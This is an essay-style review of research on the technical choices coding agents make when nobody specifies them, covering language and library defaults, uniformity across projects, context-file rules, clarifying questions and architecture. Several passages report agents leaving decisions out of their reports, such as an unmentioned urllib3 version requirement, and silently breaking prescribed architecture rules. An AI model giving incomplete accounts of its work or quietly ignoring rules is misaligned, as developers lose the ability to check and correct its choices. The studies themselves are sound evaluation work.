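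Their main example is TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which programmers can declare what kind of data each variable holds. It grew by 66% in a year and became the most used language on GitHub in August 2025. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2025), gives these figures but describes only correlations between AI adoption and language choice. It also notes that nearly every major framework for web pages now starts new projects in TypeScript, which would raise its use even without AI. Declared types also help a computer catch mistakes in generated code, so agents could favour TypeScript even if their output never entered any training data.

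GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), summarised in ITmedia's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), gives newer figures. More than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. Among repositories created in 2026, TypeScript was the main language in 35% of those with signs of agent use and 24% of those without.

That 11-point gap is nearly as large among repositories created before 2026, at 27% against 17%, and many of those projects must have settled on a language before an agent touched them. Much of the gap may therefore come from the kind of developer who uses agents rather than from the agents' influence. ITmedia also reports that when nobody specifies a language, agents choose from a narrower range and choose TypeScript most often, which is more direct evidence for the first step of the loop.

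Some popular languages have declined anyway. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers in mid-2026. According to ITmedia's *「JavaScriptを抜いた」 10年かけて首位になった言語は？* (2026), the survey found that JavaScript and Java have declined steadily since peaking around 2019 or 2020, although models write both well. PHP's share fell from 32% to 16% in five years, which fits the loop better. Rust is much less widely used than Java, but its number of contributors on GitHub doubled in the past year, the fastest growth of any language.

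Changes between model generations are also evidence against a fixed loop. Amplifying compared Fable 5's top picks with those of the February models in 19 categories, and the leader changed in six. Custom code replaced Redis as the leader in caching, and TanStack Query overtook Zustand for managing an app's data. Some tools kept first place with a smaller share, such as Vercel for hosting, which fell from 77% to 50%. Others gained, including GitHub Actions, which reached 100%. Some of these changes are based on very few picks (the new leader in background jobs had 5 out of 17), but a process that only strengthened incumbents wouldn't produce so many losses within a year.

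The middle step of the loop is the least certain, because model makers rarely disclose how much agent-written code they train on or how they filter it, and adoption figures can't fill that gap. The Qwen3 experiment shows that extra exposure can shift a model's choices, but most of the effect came in the first third of the training. A tool that appears twice as often in the training data may therefore be chosen much less than twice as often.

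### Uniformity across projects

Even without a loop, millions of developers using a few models could end up with very similar programs. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, looked for this similarity in 61,565 programs submitted to Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, between 2019 and mid-2026. One measure was the random seed, a number that makes a program's random steps repeatable. Its value is usually arbitrary, but programmers have long liked 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel.

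When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, about 42% of the submissions that set a seed used 42 as the seed, and the share was rising by 0.3 points a month. Afterwards it rose by about 1.2 points a month, reaching 91.9% in May 2026. Variable names and the code for loading and plotting data also became more alike, but the overall approaches and the calls to machine-learning algorithms did not.

Burtch's explanation is that contestants tell the assistant which algorithm they want and leave the rest to it, so only the delegated choices converge. He didn't observe the prompts. Kaggle also rewards people for standing out, so approaches may converge more elsewhere. If he is right, a request like "let customers upload invoices", which delegates nearly every choice, will lead to results much more uniform than contest entries.

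*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of 50 long-lived projects from 2021, 2024 and 2026, and found no consistent rise in how much the functions within a project resemble one another. Similarity fell in the Java projects and didn't change significantly in the Python ones. However, many projects could adopt the same storage library without affecting this measure.

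Uniformity has advantages. If the bookkeeping firm's developer leaves, her replacement will probably already know a common upload library. A widely used library also has more people finding its faults, and programs that share conventions are easier to connect. Marchezan and colleagues add that shared conventions may make code easier to maintain.

When many developers rely on the same tools, one fault can hit all of them at once, as happened with the recent failures at Amazon's cloud and the security company CrowdStrike that Burtch mentions. Newer tools may also attract too few users to improve. Twist and colleagues warn of a cycle in which models trained on their own output become less and less diverse. These harms fall largely on other people, so a developer who studied all the options might still pick the common library. Comparing the agent's choice with hers would then show no difference,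 even though many such choices together could do harm.

Custom code could also spread the same fault. If agents write nearly identical login systems for a thousand firms, those firms may have the same security hole even though they share no package, and no maintainer can fix it for all of them with one update. It is unclear how often firms now build software they would once have bought. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the function with coding agents, yet purchased software's share of US investment has grown. Neither measure includes the login systems that agents wrote because nobody told them to use a service.

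## What makes an agent follow the project's preferences instead of its own?

The bookkeeping firm can't retrain the model behind its agent, but it has some control over what the agent reads before choosing. Existing code, instructions in a context file and the developer's answers to questions can all move the agent away from the defaults it learned in training, though not equally well.

### Existing code

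Suppose the firm's website sends invoices to a phone app. It can send each invoice's identifier as a number, 7, or as text, "7". Either format works, but an app that expects one may fail when it receives the other. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how coding agents make this choice and five others like it.

The study used a small task-management program written in Python. Agents were asked to add a feature that fetches a single task, and hidden tests accepted either option for each choice. The agents were Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Sol. The whole study took 5,625 sessions, each starting from a fresh copy of the code.

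| Choice | What the agents do by default | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Number: 7 | Text: "7" |
| Field names | project_id | projectId |
| Names of yes-or-no fields | completed | is_completed |
| Format of a reply | The data alone | The data inside a wrapper labelled "data" |
| Errors | The new code writes the error reply itself | The new code signals an error and shared code writes the reply |
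| Turning a priority into a label | Look it up in a table | Go through a chain of if-statements |

To find the defaults, the researchers removed all the existing code for similar features. The agents then chose the option in the middle column in 359 of 360 sessions. When the researchers restored six features, three for tasks and three for projects, and wrote all of them the other way, the agents followed the existing code, again in 359 of 360 sessions. A few examples to copy can therefore almost entirely override a default that agents follow nearly every time in an empty project.

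The location of the examples mattered more than their number. The table shows how often agents adopted an option when only some of the existing files used it.

| Files using the option | Task files | Project files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 21% | 0% |
| 2 of 3 | 49% | 0% |
| 3 of 3 | 96% | 4% |

The new feature belonged to the task code, and agents nearly always copied from that code. Overlooking the project files doesn't fully explain this. In 45 sessions, Sonnet 4.6 had to choose an identifier format, and some project files used text identifiers. Those files were in its context every time, and in 22 of the transcripts it discussed the conflict but still followed the task files.

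Within the task code, the choice some models made also depended on which files contained the examples. When two of the three task files used text identifiers, GPT-6 Sol used text in all 15 sessions if those files handled updating and listing tasks, but in none if they handled creating and updating tasks. For field names, Sonnet 4.6 copied a single example in the listing file 11 times out of 15, but never copied the examples when there were two in the other files. Placement had no clear effect on Opus 4.8. Zhu and colleagues can't explain the listing file's influence. It may be because that file is the most similar to the new feature, since both send task data back to the user.

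In these trials, the request told agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, which probably helped. The researchers' own program was small and written in a single language, so they also ran part of the experiment in four open-source projects, in Python, Go and TypeScript. Agents got no guidance about the choice in those projects, yet for error handling they matched the neighbouring code in all 945 working solutions that could be classified.

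The overall 85% for reply formats overstates how readily agents followed the neighbouring code, because in about half of those sessions that code already used the agents' default format. Where the neighbouring code used the wrapper, agents adopted it in 148 of 210 sessions (70%). In the Go project, Sonnet 4.6 kept to its default in all 30 such sessions.

The experiment measures imitation, because it compares agents' choices with patterns that researchers planted. Whether imitation serves the user depends on the code. Suppose the bookkeeping site already stores profile pictures on the server's disk, at web addresses that anyone can open. An agent that stores invoices the same way will keep them with the German hosting company, as the owner promised customers, but it will also let strangers read them. Public addresses were reasonable for profile pictures, but nothing in the code shows that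 they were meant only for pictures.

An earlier agent, rather than a person, may have set the project's precedent. Later agents will tend to copy that agent's defaults, perhaps even after the firm switches to a newer model that would have chosen something else for a new project.

### Written rules

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether instructions could overrule existing code. They wrote all six existing features one way and asked the agents to write the new one the other way, which also went against the agents' defaults. Some requests included a written rule, such as "Serialize task identifiers as strings in the new endpoint", and a statement that it took precedence over the existing code. Others included only a line of example code, or both the rule and the example.

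The table shows how many of 15 sessions both passed the tests and used the requested option.

| Choice and model | No guidance | Example | Rule | Rule and example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier, Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Identifier, GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| Reply format, Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| Reply format, GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total of 60 | 0 | 38 | 59 | 60 |

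Putting an example in the request failed only with Sonnet 4.6, which never adopted text identifiers after seeing one. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent treats an example as one more precedent to weigh against those in the project, while a rule specifies which precedent to follow.

The rule worked just as well when it was in a context file, with 60 successes out of 60. In the four open-source projects, a rule about the reply format raised successes from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120. These results suggest that the firm's developer could control many small choices with one sentence each.

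The conditions were favourable, though, because each rule addressed the decision the agent was about to make and explicitly outranked the existing code. The experiment didn't test what happens when a developer writes only "use text identifiers" and doesn't give the rule priority over existing code. The agent also had few other instructions to follow. By contrast, *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) found that context files in use had a median length of 142 lines, and it cites research showing that agents follow instructions less closely as a session goes on.

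### Does this extend to libraries?

None of the six choices involved a library, a database or a service. Existing code may well influence choices of that kind even more. If a project already has an upload library, the agent can use it without installing anything, and can learn about it from the manifest without having to open the right file.

Other differences could weaken the effect. An agent can write "7" as easily as 7, but it may be much better with one library than another. If a rule requires the less familiar library, the agent might fail repeatedly and then switch back to the familiar one. In the older experiment by Zhang and colleagues, models replaced the service already in the code in 2% of answers, so they didn't always follow precedent. And if agents neglect code in other parts of a project, an agent working on the tax reports might write its own date-handling code even though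 the invoice pages already have some.

A registered experiment by Lulla and Zhang is designed to test how written instructions affect an agent's choice between writing a function itself and installing a package for it. Claude Code and Codex will each work on five projects: a web server, a file-sharing client, a command shell, a data store and a message broker. Each project has five stages, in both Python and JavaScript, and the agent faces this choice at every stage.

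The main comparison has three conditions. In one, the project has no context file. In the others, the file tells the agent to prefer existing libraries or to prefer custom code. If instructions work, the share of decisions where the agent installs a package should rise in the first case and fall in the second. Eight further hypotheses cover, among other things:

- whether a prohibition works better than a preference
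- whether lists of approved or banned packages change which library the agent picks
- whether a tool for searching package registries makes agents install more
- whether agents stop to ask about a library when their settings allow it.

Lulla and Zhang will also measure disclosure. If an agent uses five new libraries and names three of them in its reply, its coverage is 60%. They predict that coverage will stay below 100% even when the context file tells the agent to list every new library.

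The protocol sets out the hypotheses and analysis before any data collection and contains no results. Its projects resemble exercises in which programmers rebuild well-known tools to learn how they work. An agent that recognises the exercise may write more code itself than it would for a bookkeeping website, so the differences between conditions should be more reliable than the overall rate at which agents build things themselves. Each combination will run only once, unless a preliminary set of 100 sessions shows that repeated runs often give different results.

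The study will show whether agents follow general instructions about libraries. A separate weakness of context files is that their instructions may not reflect what anyone wants, and the study won't measure that.

### How often context files are wrong

Ghimire and Damian compared 3,602 context files from 3,346 open-source projects with the code they describe. They checked 41,090 mentions of a file or folder and 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or outside libraries.

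The descriptions of files and folders were mostly accurate. A program failed to find 5.3% of the paths, but many of these were examples or referred to something outside the project. After checking a sample by hand, the researchers estimated that 2.2% of all paths were real errors. Slightly more than half of these were wrong from the start, and the rest became outdated. When moving code made a path outdated, someone eventually corrected or removed the path in 61% of cases, usually in the same change that moved the code.

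The rules were less accurate. The code already broke 33 of the 184 rules (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of those were still broken at the end of the study. The share was highest for rules about outside libraries, at 24%, compared with 15% for rules about the project's own parts. The true rates are probably higher, because when the researchers reviewed 40 rules that the automatic check had passed, they found that the code broke 5 of them.

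A rule can be correct even if the project's existing code breaks it. One project banned the interface library MUI while its code still imported it in 132 places, and the file containing the ban explained that the team was removing it. Another barred its business code from using a standard Go package for handling data, though that code imported the package 107 times. Both rules probably describe what the teams want from new code, and the imports are what they haven't yet replaced.

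In such a project, the rule and the surrounding code give the agent conflicting evidence. The results of Zhu and colleagues suggest that the agent will usually follow the rule if the rule states that it overrides existing code. Without that statement, it is hard to predict which the agent will follow. Ghimire and Damian recommend writing down the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change. They also cite a census of popular GitHub projects in which 74% of the instructions to agents gave no reason, so an agent often can't tell a permanent ban from a half-finished migration.

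The two researchers checked whether agents break these rules more often than people do, but found too few violations to tell. Of 1,728 changes that showed traces of an agent and touched code covered by a rule, 5 added a violation, as did 9 of 5,752 other changes. Most of these changes may never have involved a chance to break the rule.

Context files are also imperfect evidence of what a principal wants. About a quarter of those in the study first appeared in a change with visible traces of an agent. If the agent described its own choices in the file and nobody edited them, later agents will read those choices as the project's rules. In a survey of 99 practitioners that Ghimire and Damian cite, developers said they changed their rules mainly to correct the AI's errors, which suggests that a rule is often added only after an agent has made the unwanted choice and somebody has noticed.

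### When a question is worth asking

An agent could learn about a preference earlier by asking. Every question interrupts somebody, however, so it is worth asking only if

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the answer changes the agent's choice, L is the loss avoided when it does, and c is the cost of the interruption.

Suppose answering a question takes the firm's developer 5 minutes. If there is a 20% chance that she would want a different upload library, and replacing it later would take 15 minutes, asking saves 3 minutes on average, which is less than the time she spends answering. The agent should pick one without asking. If there is a 25% chance that the firm needs different storage, and moving the invoices later would take 40 hours, asking saves 10 hours on average. The agent should ask, even if she would have to spend an hour talking to the owner before she could answer.

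Asking the user helps only if the answer might change the agent's choice, and the chance of that can be low even when the agent is very unsure. For example, an agent gains nothing by asking which of two upload libraries to use if both would suit the firm. Whether asking helps also depends on who answers. If the agent asks "Where should I store the invoices?", the developer will probably name the server's disk, which she would reject if she knew its risks. A better question is "Do any agreements limit where customers' documents may be kept?", because it gives her a reason to consult the owner.

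### Finding the questions that matter

By default, agents ask few of the right questions. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this with ClarifyCodeBench, which contains 419 programming tasks with missing details and 80 complete tasks that check for needless questions. Each incomplete task comes with a list of key questions and their answers. An agent could ask up to five questions per task, and a language model judged whether each one matched a key question. No person took part in the exchange.

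The table gives averages over four models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Method | Share of its questions that were key | Share of the key questions it asked |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides when to ask | 42% | 19% |
| A second agent reviews that decision | 33% | 24% |
| Ask when sample programs behave differently | 17% | 28% |
| CONTRA | 45% | 38% |

The researchers' own method, CONTRA, first has the model list as many questions as it can, with two plausible answers to each. It then drops those that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, the model writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other, and runs all six on the same inputs. CONTRA keeps the question if at least two programs in each group agree on an output and the groups' outputs differ. Requiring two programs to agree makes it less likely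 that a single faulty program will trigger a question. After every reply, the model reconsiders which of the remaining questions it still needs to ask.

The first column of the table implies that if each question takes 5 minutes to answer, CONTRA uses about 11 minutes of the user's time for every key question it asks, and the method in the third row uses about 30. A key question has to save more time than that to justify the interruptions. The second column shows that even CONTRA left 62% of the key questions unasked.

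Fang and colleagues also tested two complete coding agents, Claude Code and OpenHands, both running a fairly small open model, Qwen3.8-27B. Claude Code asked 6% of the key questions, OpenHands 8% and CONTRA 21%. Claude Code normally runs Anthropic's models, which may well ask more.

Asking more of the key questions improved the finished code only slightly. With GPT-5.5, CONTRA raised the share of key questions asked from 15%, when the model decided for itself, to 37%, but the share of programs that passed the tests rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the pass rate rose from 56.1% to 57.3%. Some programs probably failed for unrelated reasons. The models had probably also guessed many of the answers correctly, which would make those questions less useful to ask, even though the benchmark counted them as key.

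### What answers are worth when the agent can't guess

Questions helped far more in a study of real commissions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 software projects from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, where each client had paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and can ask as many questions as it likes before it starts to build, but gets no answers after that. A project counts as a success only if the program passes every acceptance test.

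A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, plays the client in these conversations and is given the full requirements. Another copy of the model checks each of the client's replies for accuracy before the coding agent sees it. The requirements come from recorded conversations between real clients and freelancers, which GPT-6 Astra analysed and two people cross-checked.

GPT-6 Astra completed 67% of the projects, the most of the nine models. It had helped write the tasks and tests, which might have given it an advantage. The researchers varied how much two of the other models could find out. The table shows the percentage of projects completed.

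| Model | No questions | Questions allowed | Full requirements at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

Asking the client questions closed more than half of the gap in scores between the incomplete request and the full requirements. Some of that gain comes from how the benchmark tests programs. The tests only work if a program starts, takes input and formats its output in specific ways, and the agent had to get some of these details from the client. An agent that couldn't ask might have written a good program that the tests couldn't use, so the low scores in the first column don't mean that 95% of the programs would have disappointed a client.

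A model can fill many of the gaps in small programming exercises, such as those in ClarifyCodeBench, by guessing the conventional answer. Guessing fails for a client's preferred file format or refund policy, which have no conventional answer, so asking helps. The bookkeeping firm's invoices involve both kinds of gap, since an agent can guess who should see them but not what the owner promised.

The simulated client was also easier to consult than most real ones because it knew every requirement from the first message. In the original conversations, clients mentioned, on average, 69% of the requirements missing from their first request within the first quarter of the exchange, and the rest later. Some of those later requirements may have occurred to them only once they saw part of the work, in which case an agent couldn't have learned them by asking everything at the start.

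Even when the client answers, the agent may misunderstand. When Li and colleagues questioned the agents afterwards, the nine models were wrong on 3 to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

SWE-Clar left agents free to choose how the program worked internally, so its scores don't show whether the agents asked about libraries or data stores, or whether the clients would have cared which ones were used.

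### Questions about cloud services

In *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis*, Yang, Gruizenga and colleagues (2026) studied choices closer to the firm's storage problem. They had a model rewrite 300 detailed requests for Terraform files as a customer might phrase them. For example, a request for a database with two copies and a rule for dividing users between them became a complaint that the database was slow in other regions.

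The agent could ask 5, 10 or 15 yes-or-no questions. The user was again a language model, which answered based on a finished target configuration. The score measured how closely the agent's result matched this target, first in structure (which services it included and how they connected) and then in exact settings.

The researchers' method has the model draft ten different configurations and looks for points where they disagree. It prefers questions that split the drafts evenly, measured by the entropy

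H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

where q is the share of drafts on one side. If five of ten drafts include a backup database, H is 1 bit, the most that a yes-or-no answer can provide. If nine include it, H is only 0.47. After each answer, the method discards the drafts that don't fit and writes new ones when too few remain.

With Claude Opus 4.6 and five questions, the method scored 65% on structure and 32% on exact settings. When the model made up its own questions instead, it scored 53% and 26%. Extra questions helped only moderately. With the much older GPT-4o-mini, going from 5 questions to 15 raised the structure score from 49% to 55%.

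These scores look low partly because the target was only one of many configurations that could have satisfied the request. A different range of network addresses counted as an error even if it would have worked as well. The low scores therefore exaggerate how often a real customer would object.

Terraform's own checks didn't separate good matches from bad ones. About 90% of the configurations passed at the first attempt, whichever method produced the questions, and 97 to 99% passed after one repair. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent also can't find the right answer by trial and error, because running the file creates real infrastructure that costs money. That makes L large in the rule for asking and makes early questions more valuable here than in ordinary programming.

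### Choices the agent does not treat as open

The methods of Yang and colleagues and of Fang and colleagues compare a model's drafts, so they reveal a choice only if the drafts differ. If all ten drafts put the storage in Virginia, H is zero and the agent never asks about the region. The agents in Zhu and colleagues' empty project made the same choice in 359 of 360 sessions, so comparing drafts would hardly ever have prompted those questions either. The stronger the default, the less likely the agent is to ask about it, however much the answer might matter to the user.

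CONTRA writes programs for both answers to a question, so it doesn't depend on the model's drafts disagreeing by chance. But it keeps the question only if the answers lead to different outputs. A program that stores an invoice on the server's disk and one that stores it in Amazon's S3 would return the same file to the same customer, so CONTRA would probably discard the question of where to store it. Most of the design decisions in the invoice request are of this kind.

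An agent can also report its decisions afterwards, but its reports leave many out. Fang and colleagues built a Claude Code add-on in which a second model reviews the finished change without seeing the agent's account. On 40 small tasks in Python projects, the agent and the reviewer together listed 262 decisions. The reviewer found 116 of these (44%) that the agent hadn't reported, and missed 89 that the agent had. The study didn't ask developers how many of the decisions they would have wanted to know about.

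One of their demonstrations shows how a decision can go unreported. A developer asks an agent to add support for Brotli, a way of compressing web pages, to the Python library Requests. The agent adds it, updates the documentation and reports that Brotli works where available. Brotli support needs version 1.25 or later of another library, urllib3, but the project still accepts 1.21.1. Someone with an older version of urllib3 would read the documentation, expect Brotli and not get it. The developer hadn't said whether to raise the minimum version, and the agent didn't mention that choice in its report.

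A written rule could fill part of this gap by requiring the agent to ask about a certain kind of decision, instead of specifying the answer. For example, the bookkeeping firm's context file could require the agent to ask before choosing where customers' documents go. The developer could write this rule without knowing the right answer, and the agent wouldn't have to recognize on its own that the choice was open. Zhu and colleagues tested only rules that specified the answer, so it is unclear how reliably agents would follow a rule to ask.

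Somebody would also have to think of writing the rule. The owner doesn't know that an upload button involves choosing a storage company, and the developer, who doesn't know about the contract, has no reason to think the choice needs a rule.

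## What architecture does an agent build when none is specified?

The bookkeeping firm's developer can see which upload library the agent picked by reading one line of the manifest. The program's architecture is harder to identify. The agent might write one long function that receives an invoice, saves it, updates the customer's account and emails the accountant, or it might split those steps into four parts that pass messages to each other. To tell which design it chose, the developer would have to read several files and work out which code calls which.

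Ordinary tests don't reveal the choice either. A test that uploads an invoice and checks that it appears in the right account will pass with both designs. The developer may notice the difference only months later, when an email service failure breaks the upload page, or when changing the emails requires editing the code that saves invoices.

### How the request shapes the structure

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Without Architects*, use the term "vibe architecting" for architecture that results from prompts instead of deliberate, recorded design. It extends "vibe coding", the practice of building software by describing it in ordinary language. From a survey of six coding tools, they identify five ways in which structural decisions get made without anyone treating them as such:

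- The developer selects a model, and different models write differently structured code.
- The agent divides the job among sub-agents, and the division of work becomes the division of the program.
- Nobody sets any rules, so the agent falls back on what it learned in training.
- The agent starts from a template that already includes a framework, a database and a login system, or generates a whole project from one prompt.
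- The tool determines how the program connects to outside services, either through a standard protocol or through code written for each service.

These mechanisms are plausible, but the survey doesn't measure how much each one matters. To illustrate them, the researchers had Claude Code build three versions of a customer-service chatbot.

| What the prompt asked for | What the agent added | Size |
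|---|---|---|
| Answers from a list of common questions | A loader for the list and a chat handler | 141 lines, 2 files |
| Answers in a fixed data format, with validation | A format checker, a retry routine and a fallback answer | 472 lines, 4 files |
| The ability to search articles, look up accounts and call a human | A tool registry, a loop for running tools and an SQLite database | 827 lines, 6 files |

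The prompts Konrad and colleagues compared asked for different features, so their conclusion that wording alone produced different systems for the same task is too strong. A chatbot that can look up accounts needs more code than one that can't. They also ran each prompt only once, so they can't tell how much the structure varies between runs of the same prompt. A proper test of wording would describe identical features in several ways and run each description many times.

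The demonstration is more informative about details that the prompts, as the paper summarises them, left open. The agent chose to retry failed answers and store the chatbot's state in a database, and it used the web framework Express in all three versions. Konrad and colleagues point out that agents make such decisions together, within seconds, and leave no record of the reasons. A developer who reviews the finished chatbot can see the database but not the point at which someone could have questioned the need for it.

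### Requirements without an architecture

Canedo (2026) tested more directly what an agent builds when nobody describes a structure, in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*. The program was a task manager with users, projects, comments and notifications. It had to handle 25 routes, each combining a web address with an operation such as creating a task.

In three trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received only the features, routes and data fields. It covered all 25 routes every time and produced a working demonstration. The design was flat, with functions that handled requests directly and read from and wrote to one shared data store.

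In three other trials, the model also received a prose description of an architecture with a router, five services and an event bus, which passes messages between the other components. Each service had to keep its own data and could not call another service directly. None of the three trials without the description produced an event bus.

Another copy of Sonnet 4.6 then rated each program from 1 to 10 on four scales, without being told which type of specification the program came from. The overall score is the average of the four ratings.

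| Score | Requirements only | With the architecture described |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the architecture | 3.00 | 7.67 |
| Compliance with its rules | 3.00 | 8.00 |
| Completeness | 7.00 | 9.00 |
| Code quality | 7.33 | 9.00 |
| Overall | 5.08 | 8.42 |

Canedo takes the rise from 5.08 to 8.42 as evidence that architecture guidance matters. Nearly three quarters of the rise comes from the first two rows, which measure how well a program matches a description that the agent in the left-hand column never saw. That agent could have scored well only by guessing the design. Completeness has a similar problem, because Canedo defines it as covering the specified components as well as the operations. This may be why the programs lost three points on completeness even though every route worked.

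Code quality is the fairest of the four comparisons, and the gap there is 1.67 points. Each condition had only three trials, but the gap probably isn't pure chance, because Sonnet 4.6 scored 8 or 9 on code quality in all 15 trials where it was given an architecture description, whatever the format.

The judge's scores may also be unreliable. When GPT-5 rescored a sample of the programs, its overall scores correlated only moderately with Sonnet's (0.47), and the sample included none of the requirements-only trials. The judge gave the requirements-only programs 3 out of 10, but an automatic check rated them 96.8% compliant with the architecture and found no broken rules. Although the check was written for this exact architecture, it mostly looked at which files exist and what they import, so it could miss a design in which everything shares one store, and a busy reviewer could miss it too.

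The agent used about as many tokens with a description of the architecture (433,000) as without one (436,000). The description's format made little difference to Sonnet 4.6 but a great deal to weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash implemented 33% of the routes when it read the architecture as prose, and all of them when it read the same content as TypeScript interfaces, which are code listing each service's operations and data.

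*Formal Architecture Descriptors as Navigation Primitives for AI Coding Agents* (Jin, 2026) reports that an agent took 33 to 44% fewer steps to locate code when it had a description of the architecture. The tasks involved no design work, so they don't show whether agents that read such a file make better design decisions.

### Is a flat design a fault?

The task manager kept all its data in memory and had at most seven components. Many good engineers would give a program that small a flat design, and nobody in the requirements-only trials had asked for services. The low scores show that the agent departed from Canedo's design, but they don't establish whether a user would have chosen differently. Testing whether users would have done so would require giving experienced developers the same requirements and seeing what they build, or asking them to compare the two designs without knowing which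 one Canedo had specified.

The prescribed architecture also created a problem that the flat design avoids. When someone comments on a task, the program has to notify the task's assignee. With a shared store, the code looks up the assignee directly. Under Canedo's rules, the comment service can't query the task service to find out who that is. Agents given the prose description improvised workarounds, and some silently broke the rule.

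Separation becomes worthwhile when different people maintain different parts, or when one part has to run on its own machine. Suppose the bookkeeping firm's developer would need 10 extra hours to build separate services now, or 30 hours to split up a flat design later. If there is a 20% chance that she will ever need to split it, waiting adds 6 hours on average, so the flat design is the better choice. At 50%, waiting adds 15 hours on average, so she should separate the parts now. The agent can't estimate that chance from a request for an upload button.

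Asking for more structure can also make the program less likely to work. Canedo cites *Constraint Decay*, in which adding architectural constraints lowered agents' performance by an average of 30 percentage points across 80 tasks. Ghimire and Damian report a 27-point drop in tests passed for what appears to be the same experiment. They also cite research in which more capable models tended to write more bloated and tightly connected code, even with detailed prompts. A developer who wants services therefore has to ask for them and check that the agent delivered both the services and the features.

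Other structural omissions are faults by any standard. *Context Before Code* (Shuvo, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a small team that used a language model to build a learning platform shared by several organisations. The platform needed tenant isolation, meaning that no organisation could see another's projects. The first routes the model wrote did not filter database queries by project, so a user of one project might have been able to read another's data.

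The bookkeeping site could have the same fault. If the agent's code fetches an invoice by its number without checking whose it is, customers who open invoices from their own account pages will see the right documents. But a customer who changes 412 to 413 in the web address could see someone else's invoice. A test that opens only the user's own invoices would still pass.

The team found the problem by reading the queries and by creating several organisations and trying to access one from another. It then added a project check to each query by hand. The problem is architectural rather than a single mistake, because every current and future query needs the check. An alternative is to send all queries through one piece of code that always adds the check, so that new routes get it automatically.

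Shuvo and colleagues listed isolation as a requirement before they started, but they don't say whether the prompts for those routes mentioned it. They report that the model usually left out isolation and permission checks unless a prompt asked for them. Their account is retrospective, covers only two systems and gives no counts, so it shows that the fault can happen but not how often.

### What happens after many changes

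A structure that suits the first version of a program can make the program harder to extend as an agent keeps adding to it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had 15 coding agents repeatedly extend their own programs across 36 problems, with 196 stages in total. The instructions described what each version should do but not how to structure it internally. The best agent passed 14.8% of the stages, and no agent solved a whole problem.

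The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as that of 473 open-source Python projects and 2.0 times as "eroded". Erosion is the share of a program's complexity contained in functions above a complexity threshold. The open-source projects also deteriorated over time, but less often and by less. They were solving different problems from the agents, which could explain part of the difference. The benchmark dates from March 2026, and newer agents may do better.

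*Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (Sagenschneider, 2026) kept the task fixed and varied the architecture and the instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 made 60 successive changes to each of two versions of a veterinary clinic's program, each time adding or revising a rule about registering pet owners. One version uses Spring, a common Java framework, where a new rule is usually a few more lines in an existing function. The other uses OfficeFloor, a much less common framework, where a new rule is a separate small function that the developer wires into a chain.

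The agent worked under five conditions, with ten runs of each in both versions:

- It received only the change request.
- It also received a paragraph asking for well-structured code.
- An automatic check triggered one round of rewriting when a change scored badly.
- It received the formula behind that score.
- A second AI agent reviewed each change for structure, and the first agent then acted on the review.

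Total complexity varied little across the ten combinations, with a standard count of the branches in the code averaging between 597 and 694. The instructions affected where in the code the complexity was, mainly in the Spring version. The table shows averages over the last 12 changes.

| Version and condition | Share of all changes in the most-changed file | Share of complexity in the most complex file |
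|---|---|---|
| Spring, change request only | 34.4% | 19.7% |
| Spring, with the formula | 12.2% | 7.8% |
| OfficeFloor, change request only | 10.6% | 8.6% |
| OfficeFloor, with the AI reviewer | 15.4% | 13.5% |

To compare the two versions, Sagenschneider calculates how far the first four conditions moved each measure:

S = (highest average − lowest average) / mean of the averages

If the most-changed file received 30%, 20%, 20% and 10% of the changes under the four conditions, S would be 20/20, or 100%. S was actually 110% for Spring and 11% for OfficeFloor, a ratio of 10. The ratio ranges from 2.7 to 10 on the 11 placement measures the paper highlights. Across all 200 measures in the study, the median ratio is 1.38, so the large difference is specific to how concentrated the code and the changes are.

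The AI reviewer was the only condition that clearly changed the OfficeFloor version. It made the code more concentrated, while the number of files and the connections between classes stayed about the same. A prompt affects how the agent adds the next rule, whereas a reviewer can propose merging functions that already exist.

Neither instructions nor review stopped the agent from breaking earlier work. It implemented the newest rule correctly at least 98% of the time in every condition. But when the agent was given only the change request, its program passed all the tests for every rule so far at 27% of the last 12 stages in the Spring version and 33% in the OfficeFloor version. With the AI reviewer, these figures were 3% and 13%. The averages are imprecise because most runs scored either near zero or quite high, but there is no sign that reviewing the structure protected the older rules.

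There are also reasons to doubt that OfficeFloor's architecture caused the resistance to the prompts. Sagenschneider created and maintains the framework, and discloses this. The OfficeFloor project also contained a guide telling the agent to write small, single-purpose functions, while the Spring guide only asked for ordinary conventions. The agent may simply have been following the OfficeFloor guide, since written rules can be very effective. A planned follow-up will remove the prescriptive wording.

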